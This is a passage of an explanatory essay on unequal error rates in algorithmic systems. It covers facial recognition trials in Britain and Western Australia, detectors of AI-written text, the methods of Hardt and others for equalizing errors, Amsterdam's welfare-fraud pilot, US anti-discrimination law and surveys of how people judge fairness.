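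The laboratory found these differences statistically significant, but the exact ratios are unreliable. The volunteers included 60 Black women with about ten photographs each, so a few women who resembled someone in the database could account for many of the errors. The rate for white volunteers is even less reliable, because they supplied roughly 1,600 of the searches and an error rate of 0.04% amounts to about one wrong result. The measured rate for Black volunteers was over 100 times as high, but one or two more errors among white volunteers would have cut that ratio sharply.

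Raising the threshold to 0.9 left no false positives in any group, but the program then missed more of the people who were in the database: 13% of Black people, 9% of white people and 2% of Asian people. The change made false positive rates equal but left miss rates unequal. Whether a miss is bad for the person depends on why police are searching, since it may help a suspect but harm a missing person.

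The size of the database also matters. If every photograph adds the same small, independent chance of a false match, a search that returns one 0.04% of the time against 180,000 photographs would do so about 4% of the time against 19 million with the same mix of faces. A search with a 5.5% false match rate against the smaller database would almost always return a false match against the larger one. Real databases have a different mix and the program may not work this way, but it isn't safe to apply an error rate from a small database to a large one.

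Police could have reduced the gap before the report came out. Wilding and Boffey found in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had successfully pressed to keep using a version of the system they knew was biased, because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. In a document that Wilding and Boffey quote, police acknowledged that the change reduced bias but complained that it "had a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

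This case fits Lazar and Stone's objection to avoidable poor performance for disadvantaged groups better than it fits Hellman's account. Hellman looks for a double standard in unequal errors, but the forces were applying one threshold to everybody. Newer software was also available. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that Cognitec had reached version 5.9, and Cognitec says its upgrades greatly reduced bias. The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests on it reports high accuracy at settings with no significant variation between groups.

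### Nine wrong alerts in Western Australia

Police in Western Australia tested live facial recognition between June and October 2026. They parked marked vans with cameras in public places and compared passing faces with a list of people who were wanted, missing or otherwise of interest to police. The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports that the trial scanned 1,380,882 faces and resulted in 292 alerts and 122 arrests. Nine alerts were wrong, which the force reports as 0.00065%, a share of all faces scanned.

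That percentage is close to a false positive rate, because almost no one who walked past was on the list. An officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs the share of alerts that were wrong, which was 3.1%. Neither figure measures how many people on the list walked past without setting off an alert.

The force published no breakdown by group, although its *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026) had promised to analyse false alerts for demographic patterns. CaraComp, which sells face-matching software, reports that police linked the first eight wrong alerts to darker skin, poor lighting and low-quality reference photographs. That is a reason to look at the breakdown, but it doesn't show that error rates differ between groups.

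Nine errors can reveal only a very large gap in error rates. Suppose a group makes up a tenth of the passers-by. If two of the nine errors fell on its members, their false positive rate would be about 2.6 times everyone else's, but even if the true rates were equal, two or more errors would fall on the group over a fifth of the time. Five or more would do so less than once in a thousand trials, so five errors would be strong evidence of a gap. The force would also need to know how many people from each group walked past. It pixelated the faces of people who were not on the list and did not save them, which protects their privacy but leaves no record for counting them.

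The force relied partly on British evidence when it planned the trial. According to its *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025), its supplier was NEC. Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) describes research that had found settings at which an NEC algorithm showed no significant gaps between groups. But the researchers compared Asian, Black and white people, so their results can't establish that the technology works equally well for Aboriginal Australians.

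### How to measure the gap

Suppose everyone agrees that unequal error rates are the right test of a face matcher. They still have to decide how to measure the inequality, and reasonable measures can rank the same programs in opposite orders. Take two programs, P and Q, with these numbers of false matches per million comparisons:

| | Program P | Program Q |
|---|---|---|
| Group M | 1 | 100 |
| Group N | 20 | 200 |
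| Higher rate divided by lower | 20 | 2 |
| Higher rate divided by the geometric mean | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Difference between the rates | 19 | 100 |

Program P looks far less fair by either ratio and much fairer by the difference. It is also more accurate for both groups, so anyone in group N would choose it over Q. NIST was already facing this problem in 2022. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports that the agency found no perfectly suited measure. One difficulty was how to avoid making an algorithm with a near-zero error rate for one group look worse than one that is less accurate for everyone. NIST leaned towards dividing the worst group's rate by the geometric mean, which in this example favours Q.

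A measure could also add the gap in false positive rates to the gap in false negative rates. But false negatives are far more common, and a gap of one percentage point in their rate is over 500 times program P's false positive gap of 19 per million. Unless the measure gives false positives a very large weight, a twentyfold difference in their rate will barely affect the total.

*Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, October 2026) reports research by the testing company Fime and academic partners, which concluded that no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias in face recognition systems. Fime's *When fairness metrics disagree: operational implications for face recognition systems* describes a comparison of 19 metrics under varied conditions and reports that the metrics can lead to different conclusions. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, a paper from April 2026, proposes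 an index of how much fairness metrics conflict for a given model.

Unlike the mathematical conflicts described earlier, this disagreement doesn't depend on base rates and can arise among measures of error alone. It is also less troubling, because the choice of summary doesn't change the four error rates of Programs P and Q, and a buyer who sees all four can choose sensibly without an index. The danger is greater when a regulator or seller publishes only one number, because a seller can pick the measure that makes its product look best.

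### Detectors of AI-written text

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. People had written all of them. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-generated. All seven wrongly flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays.

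Liang and colleagues traced the problem to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so many early detectors treated predictable prose as a sign of machine writing. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their prose predictable too. To test this explanation, the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and the false positive rate fell to about 12%. When they had it simplify the American essays, the false positive rate for those essays rose to more than half.

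This experiment is better evidence than the original comparison. The writers of the two sets of essays differed in age, task and first language, and any of these might have affected the detectors. Changing the vocabulary of the same essays holds the other differences fixed. Perversely, the detectors were less likely to flag the TOEFL essays after a chatbot had edited them.

Later studies have not found the same bias everywhere. Yang Jiang and colleagues, in *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment* (2024), trained detectors on essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. The detectors were almost perfectly accurate and showed no bias against non-native speakers. Jiatao Li and Xiaojun Wan, in *Who Writes What* (2025), used essays by learners of English and native speakers. They found that a writer's proficiency and language environment consistently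 affected detectors' accuracy, while the effects of gender and academic field depended on the detector. Accuracy combines both kinds of error, so that result alone doesn't show how much more often a detector wrongly flags the work of weaker writers.

The clearest null result comes from *Different Time, Different Language* (2026), in which Adnan Al Ali, Jindřich Helcl and Jindřich Libovický tested three families of detector on Czech and found no systematic bias against non-native writers. Non-native Czech was not more predictable than native Czech, and current detectors worked well without relying on perplexity. The 2023 explanation attributed bias to predictable non-native writing and reliance on perplexity, so it would lead us to expect no bias here.

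The 61% figure therefore describes seven detectors from early 2023, not detectors in general, and the null results don't show that every current product is unbiased. A school that wants to know whether its detector is biased has to test it on a large sample of writing like its own students'. Even if a detector wrongly flags none of 91 essays, its true false positive rate could be as high as 3%.

Even modest gaps in error rates matter in practice. Suppose native and non-native speakers each submit 1,000 essays, chatbots wrote 10% of the essays in each group, and a detector catches 80% of those. If it also flags 1% of the honest essays by native speakers and 4% of those by non-native speakers, it falsely accuses 9 native speakers and 36 non-native speakers. Flags are then correct 90% of the time for native speakers but only 69% of the time for non-native speakers, so a teacher who trusts all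 flags equally is mistaken.

Text detection also differs from face matching in two ways. A short, plain paragraph may not contain enough information for anyone to tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, so some errors may be unavoidable, as they are in forecasting. The correct answer can also be unclear. A student may write an essay in her own language and have a chatbot translate it, or write it in English and have a chatbot correct the grammar. Schools differ on whether either of these counts as cheating. Researchers often avoid the problem by using essays written before chatbots existed, which leaves out the cases that teachers find hardest.

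### Outside the laboratory

The volunteers' photographs in the British test were generally sharp, and their faces filled much of the frame, whereas police searches use images from security cameras, doorbells and dashboards. Poor images mainly cause missed matches, and NIST explains that this can happen more often for some groups, because a camera may underexpose dark skin or point at the wrong angle for very tall or short people. A program with equal error rates on good portraits may therefore have unequal error rates on images from a badly lit street.

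Accuracy tests also don't measure how often police search for members of each group. The National Physical Laboratory notes that when police search for someone who is not in the database, a false match affects the person whose custody photograph comes up, not the unknown person in the photograph. Suppose the database holds 100,000 people from each of groups M and N, 2% of searches for either group produce a false match, and that match is always to someone in the same group as the person sought. If police make 3,000 searches for members of group M and 1,000 for members of group N, they will wrongly list 60 people from M and 20 from N. Although the error rates are equal, a member of group M in the database is three times as likely as a member of group N to come under suspicion. Heavier policing of a group can add to this by putting more of its members in the database.

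The consequences of a match then depend on what people do with it. The Home Office says trained staff check every result by eye and investigators must look for other evidence. Police in Western Australia also reviewed each alert before acting. The British laboratory did not test how well such checks work. Because the program picks out the faces that look most like the suspect's, the checks are likely to be least reliable when a match is false, which is when they matter most.

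As of March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to mistaken face matches. Police held one of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. A careful look at the evidence would have cleared her, whatever the program's error rates. The federation also reports that staff at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid confronted customers, and sometimes banned them from stores, because of mistaken matches. Regulators barred the company from using face recognition in its stores for five years, noting that false positives were more common in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

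A teacher has even less to check a flagged essay against than someone reviewing a face match, who can compare two photographs. The teacher can ask for earlier drafts or have the student explain the argument in person. But a student who writes simple English because it is her second language may also struggle to defend the essay aloud, and the teacher may take the student's hesitation as confirmation that AI wrote it.

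## Experiments that force error rates to be equal

Developers can try to equalize a system's error rates by changing the data it learns from, changing how it learns, or adjusting its predictions afterwards. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the best-known method, which adjusts the predictions without changing the original system. It needs only people's scores, their groups and a record of past outcomes.

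### Finding error rates that both groups can reach

At each threshold, a group has a false positive rate and a true positive rate. The true positive rate is the share of people with the trait whom the system flags, or 100% minus the false negative rate. Hardt and colleagues plot the false positive rate along the bottom of a graph and the true positive rate up the side. As the threshold falls, the points trace a curve from the bottom left, where the system flags nobody, to the top right, where it flags everybody. The more accurate the score, the further the curve bends towards the top left.

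A system can also reach points between those on the curve by choosing thresholds at random. If a bank tosses a coin for each applicant to decide which of two thresholds to apply, the group's rates will fall about halfway between the points for those thresholds. The bank can therefore reach any point within an area of the graph for each group. To make error rates equal, it picks the point in both groups' areas where mistakes cost least overall.

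Sometimes giving each group its own threshold is enough to equalize both error rates. If all of a face matcher's scores run 0.05 higher in group N than in group M but the groups are otherwise alike, they have the same curve, and setting N's threshold 0.05 above M's makes both error rates equal.

The bank's groups C and D are harder. Their applicants had only two scores, 0.6 and 0.1, and the bank refused everyone at 0.6. No pair of thresholds gives the groups the same error rates, unless the bank approves everyone or refuses everyone. It can, however, approve some of group C's applicants at 0.6 at random, which lowers both of that group's rates, and refuse some of group D's applicants at 0.1 at random, which raises both of D's. Let r be the share of C's applicants at 0.6 whom it still refuses, and q the share of D's applicants at 0.1 whom it now refuses. Equal error rates require

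false positive rates: 0.308r = 0.1 + 0.9q

true positive rates: 0.857r = 0.6 + 0.4q

The solution is r = 0.77 and q = 0.15.

| | C before | C after | D before | D after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused at 0.6 | 500 of 500 | 386 of 500 | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Refused at 0.1 | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 0 of 800 | 122 of 800 |
| False positive rate | 31% | 24% | 10% | 24% |
| True positive rate | 86% | 66% | 60% | 66% |
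| Wrong decisions | 250 | 273 | 160 | 258 |

The bank now approves 114 risky applicants from group C and refuses 122 safe ones from group D, all chosen at random. Its wrong decisions rise from 410 to about 530, compared with 550 if it approved everyone. This is an extreme case because there are only two possible scores. A score with more levels would usually give the bank better options.

Equalizing only the false positive rate would lead to fewer wrong decisions. The bank could keep its decisions for group D unchanged and refuse about a third of group C's applicants who score 0.6, for a total of about 478 wrong decisions. Hardt and colleagues call this weaker requirement "equal opportunity", because people who deserve the good outcome have the same chance of getting it in each group. When scores vary continuously, the bank can meet it by setting a threshold for each group, without a lottery.

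Hardt and colleagues also proved that if the original score is the best possible one, adjusting it to equalize error rates works at least as well as building equal error rates in from the start. If the score is slightly worse than that, the adjusted system is at most slightly worse too, though neither result guarantees that the adjusted system will be good.

### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues tried the method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for people recorded as Asian, Black, Hispanic or white. They counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the next 18 to 24 months. They imagined a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default, so lending to a defaulter costs it about 4.6 times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid. They calculated how much of the maximum profit the lender would keep under each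 rule.

| Rule | What is the same for every race | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing; each race has its most profitable threshold | 100% |
| Race-blind | The threshold | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | The share of non-defaulters approved | 92.8% |
| Equal error rates | The shares of non-defaulters and of defaulters approved | 80.2% |
| Equal selection rates | The share of everyone approved | 69.8% |

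The paper counts repayment as the "positive" result, so its false positives are loans to defaulters. If default is instead the trait being predicted, as in the bank examples, equal opportunity means equal false positive rates.

Under the race-blind rule, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default. Equal opportunity removed that gap at a cost of 7.2% of the maximum profit. Equalizing both rates cost 19.8%, because the scores were most accurate for white people and the lender had to predict everyone's behaviour as badly as it did for the group with the least accurate scores. The lender also lent more cautiously, which made loans slightly harder to get for people of every race who would not default.

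Hardt and colleagues think this expense gives the lender a reason to collect better data, because poor predictions for even a small minority reduce its profit on everyone. A real lender might not respond this way, since it could also lend less.

No lender used these rules, and the percentages are not forecasts. At the usual cutoff for ordinary loans, 18% of people defaulted on some account but only about 2% defaulted on a new loan. Hardt and colleagues used default on any account because it made the differences between the rules easier to see. It can also be observed for people whom a particular lender would have refused.

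Hardt and colleagues also showed that error rates cannot be used to determine why a score treats groups differently. In one invented case, a score combines an applicant's financial record with something that only indicates race, such as a great-great-grandfather's profession. In another, the score is just the applicant's wealth, which affects repayment and differs by race. Race, score and repayment can have exactly the same statistical relationship in both cases. Equalizing the error rates takes race out of the first score but adds an adjustment for race to the second. They therefore recommend their test for finding possible problems, and say that failing it does not prove unfairness.

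### Limiting the gap during training

The method requires each applicant's group at the time of the decision, which a lender may be unable or forbidden to ask for. Zafar and colleagues avoid this by using group membership only during training. Their program searches for the most accurate rule whose error rates differ between groups by no more than a chosen tolerance.

Counting errors directly makes this search very difficult, so the program uses a substitute. A model such as logistic regression draws a boundary between the people it flags and the people it clears. For each person the model gets wrong, the program measures the distance to the boundary, and it requires these distances to be almost unrelated to group. The substitute is approximate. If two groups are the same size, ten people who are one unit on the wrong side of the boundary in one group balance five who are two units on the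 wrong side in the other, although the first group has twice as many errors.

Zafar and colleagues report that the method removes unequal error rates effectively in artificial and real data, often with little loss of accuracy. But a rule that does not use a person's group as an input has to narrow the gap through other features. If more women than men work part-time, for example, the rule may help women by treating part-time work more favourably. That would also help men who work part-time, but not women who work full-time.

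### What equality cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, used the Broward records to estimate how much equalizing error rates would harm public safety. They valued a detention rule by the violent crimes it prevents, minus a fixed amount for each person detained. The best rule without any fairness requirement detains everyone above a single risk threshold. If false positive rates must be equal, the best rule has a different threshold for each race. Any other way of equalizing them would release some defendants while detaining less risky ones of the same race. The court could swap them without changing the false positive rates and detain more people who would commit a violent crime.

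They estimate that released defendants would commit 7% more violent crime under equal false positive rates than under the single threshold. Of the people detained, 14% would be low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would have released. For equal selection rates, they estimate 9% more violent crime, with low-risk defendants making up 17% of detainees.

These are calculations from old records in one county, and nobody changed how the court worked. They count only immediate effects, which leaves out any later crime that detention causes. They also treat all violent crimes as equally harmful, and do the same for all detentions.

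These experiments also rely on arrest data. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that if rearrest data exaggerate the risk posed by Black defendants, a model that lowers their scores will look less accurate even if it has become better at predicting crime. They conclude that the apparent loss of accuracy from making COMPAS fairer comes from measuring accuracy with flawed data, and that fairness constraints can even improve predictions of violent crime. The problem with rearrest data is a strong reason to distrust a precise figure such as 7%, but the claim about violent crime is harder to establish without a reliable record of who reoffends.

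The loss of accuracy also varies from one task to another. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Rodolfa and colleagues found in 2021 that it was usually small in criminal-justice, education and housing programmes when developers adjusted the predictions after training the model. In a simulation of 20,000 people in the same work, lowering one group's threshold to 0.30 raised its false positive rate to 26.9%, the same as the other group's. This closed the gap by wrongly flagging more people in the better-treated group, which philosophers call levelling down.

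### Recent methods

Newer proposals mostly aim for smaller gaps in error rates, not exact equality. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) proposes that agencies minimize a weighted total of mistakes while keeping differences in false negative rates within a small tolerance. Zafar and colleagues had already allowed a tolerance, but Wu and colleagues add that an agency would have to state openly how bad it considers each kind of mistake. Their example is less convincing because it limits differences between races in the predicted rate of reoffending to 5 percent, which restricts selection rates rather than false negative rates. Also, if reoffending is the predicted trait, a limit on false negatives would not address ProPublica's main complaint, which concerned false positives.

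In medicine there can be a better reason to focus on false negatives. In *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026) predicted which patients would progress to kidney failure. Early treatment can delay kidney failure, so they considered a missed case much worse than a false alarm. They trained their model with a penalty for finding a smaller share of future cases among Black, Asian and non-white Hispanic patients than in a comparison group.

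A tolerance sets the largest acceptable gap, whereas a penalty sets how much accuracy the designer will trade for a smaller one. If the penalty's weight is extremely large, the best score under Nakamoto and colleagues' formula is 0 for everyone in the comparison group and 1 for everyone in the other groups. They therefore tried many weights and chose among them with a measure that rewards accuracy and counts a gap only when a group does worse than the comparison group. They report substantially smaller gaps for several groups with no appreciable loss of overall fit. This is good evidence that one error rate can be equalized with little loss of fit, but it does not show whether false alarms became more unequal.

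Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, propose a simpler method for models that take group membership as an input. They run the model twice for each person, once for each possible group, and average the two predictions. In tests on three standard datasets, including COMPAS, this reduced the gap in error rates by up to 45% and kept accuracy within half a percentage point of the original. But the method can remove only the direct effect of the group label. An applicant to the bank would get the same score whether labeled C or D, so averaging would leave the false positive rates for groups C and D at 31% and 10%.

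The broadest of these tests covers 132 prediction tasks, 120 of them built from US census survey data. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) worked with large models that learn from many tables of data and can then make predictions about a new table without further training. They added a second component that predicts each person's sex, race or other sensitive attribute from the model's internal representation, and trained the model to make those predictions fail. Measures of fairness were 32% to 75% better than for the strongest ordinary model of this type, and accuracy was 2% to 11% lower. Many users might accept a 2% loss of accuracy, but an 11% loss would be serious in a hospital or a court.

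In all three of these 2026 studies, the people who designed the method also tested it, using existing or simulated data. A system in use makes predictions about new people, who may differ from those in the test data.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud pilot

Amsterdam tried to correct a model's errors and then used the model on real welfare applications. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the result. The city gave them the model and its documentation, and ran the journalists' tests on data that privacy law barred it from sharing.

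The Netherlands had recently been through a scandal in which the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud. Amsterdam wanted its system, Smart Check, to be different. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city aimed to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. Smart Check would replace caseworkers in deciding which applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations find nothing wrong.

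*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), republished from MIT Technology Review, reports that the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not sex, age or nationality. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

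| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The third row is the false positive rate. The city chose to equalize the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That measure is also practical, since it requires checking only the flagged applications. But it is a different standard from equal error rates, and here it shows a smaller gap. By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, compared with 70% by the false positive rate.

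The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this dataset were worth investigating. At those base rates, even a model that wrongly flagged 15% of each whole group would have false positive rates of 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch applicants. The rates may also not hold for ordinary applicants, because the city's caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits.

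In 2022 the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Staff checked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

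Amsterdam then changed the weight of each case in the training data, following the pattern in this example. Suppose the data hold 100 Western applicants, 40 of them worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them worth investigating. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups contribute 50 cases worth investigating. The other 60 Western applicants count as 0.83 each and the other 40 non-Western applicants as 1.25, so both groups also contribute 50 cases not worth investigating. A model trained on the weighted data is less likely to associate non-Western applicants with errors.

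It worked on the test data, where Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrongful flags. The city's internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the reliability of a flag now differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and that full-time parents were at a greater disadvantage than before. The city had not checked for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model could still discriminate against smaller groups, such as migrant women.

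The live pilot took place in 2023. Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August, while *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, gives April to July. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The gaps returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, although the aim had been to reduce them, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

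Part of the failure came from the threshold of 0.56, which flagged too many people. More than half of the cases in the training data were worth investigating, a far larger share than among ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal of the gaps is harder to explain, and some of it may have been luck. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%, and the gap would be only about 1.4 standard errors.

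It is also unclear how well the city could compare the model with its staff. The MIT Technology Review article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the old process, making it impossible to compare their biases.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the reporters that the city could not be sure the system wasn't discriminating. He and others wanted about another year to improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023 and later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to the fall of 2024. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

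A council of benefit recipients and advocates had already told the city in March 2022 to drop Smart Check, arguing that the experiment was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Equalizing error rates would not have addressed that objection. Ending the pilot did not make the process fair either, because the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had found, in its own test, to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

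### Whether US law allows different thresholds

Amsterdam changed its training data and kept one threshold for everyone. A lender or court that followed Hardt and colleagues' method exactly would instead treat two people with the same score differently because of their race or sex, which is normally disparate treatment in the United States. Since 1991, federal law has barred employers from using different cutoffs on employment tests by race or sex, and federal credit law bars lenders from discriminating on either basis.

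Hellman argues, however, that the law restricts designers less than many of them assume. She distinguishes between using race to set the threshold and using it within a model to decide how much weight to give other facts. For instance, frequent changes of address might predict reoffending among white defendants but not among Black defendants, who may have moved for other reasons. A model that used race could give those moves no weight for Black defendants. Hellman thinks this use of race is not always illegal and could make predictions both fairer and more accurate. Her argument for using race to improve scores does not establish that separate thresholds are lawful.

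Courts are somewhat more tolerant of distinctions by sex. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS score that took the defendant's sex into account, because including sex made the score more accurate. That reasoning would be hard to extend to thresholds that equalize error rates, because they usually make decisions less accurate.

The law also treats changes made before a decision differently from changes made after it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against a city that threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. But the Court said employers may consider, while designing a test, how to make it fair to people of every race. A method like that of Zafar and colleagues, which uses group membership only in training, is easier to defend on this basis than one that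 changes a finished score, though *Ricci* did not concern machine learning.

In April 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and to begin repealing some of them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau followed the same policy in 2026 when it removed the "effects test" from its lending rules. The order did not change the ban on disparate treatment, so separate thresholds are as risky as before, but it weakened a reason for companies to look for group differences. One of its stated objections to disparate-impact liability is that it pushes businesses to take race into account, so the agencies carrying out the order are unlikely to welcome Hellman's distinction. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so disparate impact remains part of federal employment law and workers can still sue over it.

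A developer who wants smaller gaps in error rates without separate thresholds can train many models that never see race and, from the most accurate, choose the one with the smallest gaps. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite work by Black and colleagues, who found that a prediction problem almost always has several equally accurate solutions. The developer still needs to know people's race to measure the gaps, and a court might ask whether choosing a model for its smaller gaps is a decision based on race.

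## Surveys: what people judge to be fair and unbiased

Developers who can narrow only some of the gaps between groups have to choose which ones, and some researchers propose asking the public. Surveys are also relevant to the moral debate, because some of its arguments are partly claims about how people react to unequal errors. Hellman, for example, attributes the anger over COMPAS to the impression that it gave only white defendants the benefit of the doubt.

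### A choice between two bail models

Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, surveyed 502 Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Participants imagined a city choosing a model to decide who gets bail. Each participant compared two models. One treated Black and white defendants equally on one property but unequally on a second, and the other did the reverse. The properties were accuracy, the false positive rate (mistaken denials of bail), the share of defendants granted bail, and whether the model used race. The researchers tested all six pairs of properties and varied which race was disadvantaged, so each of the 12 versions had only about 42 participants.

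In one comparison, the first model was 61% accurate for both races but had false positive rates of 45% and 24%. The second had a false positive rate of 35% for both races but was 79% accurate for one and 53% accurate for the other. These are the comparisons in which participants significantly preferred equal false positive rates:

| Alternative to equal false positive rates | Race worse off under the unequal figures | Preferred equal false positive rates | Preferred the alternative | Unsure |
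|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | White | 54% | 15% | 32% |
| Equal accuracy | Black | 57% | 18% | 25% |
| Equal shares granted bail | White | 47% | 16% | 37% |

In each of the other nine versions, at least 24% of participants favoured each side.

This gives some support to ProPublica's complaint, but not to equal error rates as a whole. Harrison and colleagues left out false negatives because a requirement covering both kinds of error is hard to explain briefly. The study also didn't reproduce the COMPAS dispute exactly, since Northpointe's main defence was predictive parity, not equal accuracy.

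The wording may also have misled some participants. The survey gave the percentage of defendants "mistakenly denied bail" without explaining that this meant a percentage of those who would have come to their trial. Participants could easily have read 45% as a share of all defendants. That reading is impossible for a model with 61% accuracy, which is wrong about only 39% of defendants, but participants would have had to work this out.

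Participants also rated each model's bias and fairness separately. They leaned towards calling 16 of the 24 models unbiased or only somewhat biased, but only one fair. That model ignored race and granted bail to a larger share of Black defendants than white ones, and 81% of participants rated it mostly or completely fair. When the same model favoured white defendants, 51% gave it one of those ratings. The difference was not statistically significant in such small groups.

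People almost never called a model fair if they thought it was biased, but many thought a model could be unbiased and still unfair. One participant said that mistakenly denying bail to 35% of both races was unbiased because the rate was equal, but that it "still seems like a high error rate". Equal error rates might therefore persuade people that a system is unbiased, but not that it is fair.

Many participants preferred a human judge to either model. In the comparison with equal accuracy, 81% did when the unequal figures were worse for white defendants, and 66% did when they were worse for Black defendants.

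### Working out a person's criterion from 20 answers

In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) recruited 100 Mechanical Turk workers for a scenario about predicting crime and 100 for one about predicting skin cancer. Most people's choices fitted equal selection rates, although the researchers had expected judgments about crime prediction to fit equal false positive or false negative rates.

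Each test showed participants the race, sex and actual outcome of ten fictional people, and what two equally accurate algorithms had predicted for them. Participants picked the algorithm they considered more discriminatory. The researchers inferred participants' fairness criteria from these choices, so nobody had to name one.

There were 9,262 possible tests, and simulations showed that identifying a person's criterion would take at least 600 tests if they were chosen at random. So a program chose each test based on the person's earlier answers. It started with a 25% probability for each of four criteria: equal selection rates, equal accuracy, equal false negative rates, and equal shares of flags that are wrong. It assumed that people usually, but not always, pick the algorithm that is more unequal by their own criterion.

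Suppose one algorithm has more unequal selection rates, the other has more unequal false negative rates, and the participant picks the first. If a person who cares about selection rates would do this 70% of the time, a person who cares about false negative rates 30% of the time, and anyone else half the time, the probability of the selection-rate criterion rises from 25% to 35%. The probability of the false-negative criterion falls from 25% to 15%, and the other two stay at 25%. The program then looked for the test whose answer would best distinguish between the criteria, and it stopped after at most 20 tests.

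Equal selection rates fitted the judgments of 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario, with a probability above 80% in each case. Equal false negative rates fitted the judgments of 4% in the crime scenario and none in the cancer scenario.

Equal false positive rates were not among the four criteria. Srivastava and colleagues tested them only in a smaller follow-up, with 50 people per scenario, that left out equal selection rates. In the crime scenario, equal false positive rates matched the judgments of 32% of participants and equal false negative rates matched those of 18%, while no criterion matched the other half. Equality in the share of flags that were wrong, which is close to Northpointe's standard, matched nobody's judgments. ProPublica's standard in the COMPAS dispute therefore matched more people than Northpointe's did, but no experiment here compared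 equal false positive rates with equal selection rates.

Harrison and colleagues, who did make that comparison, suggest that the display explains much of the disagreement. Participants can easily count how many people of each race an algorithm flags, but to compare error rates they have to find the mistakes, count them by group and divide by the right total. With only ten people split by race and sex, a group's error rate might also depend on a single person.

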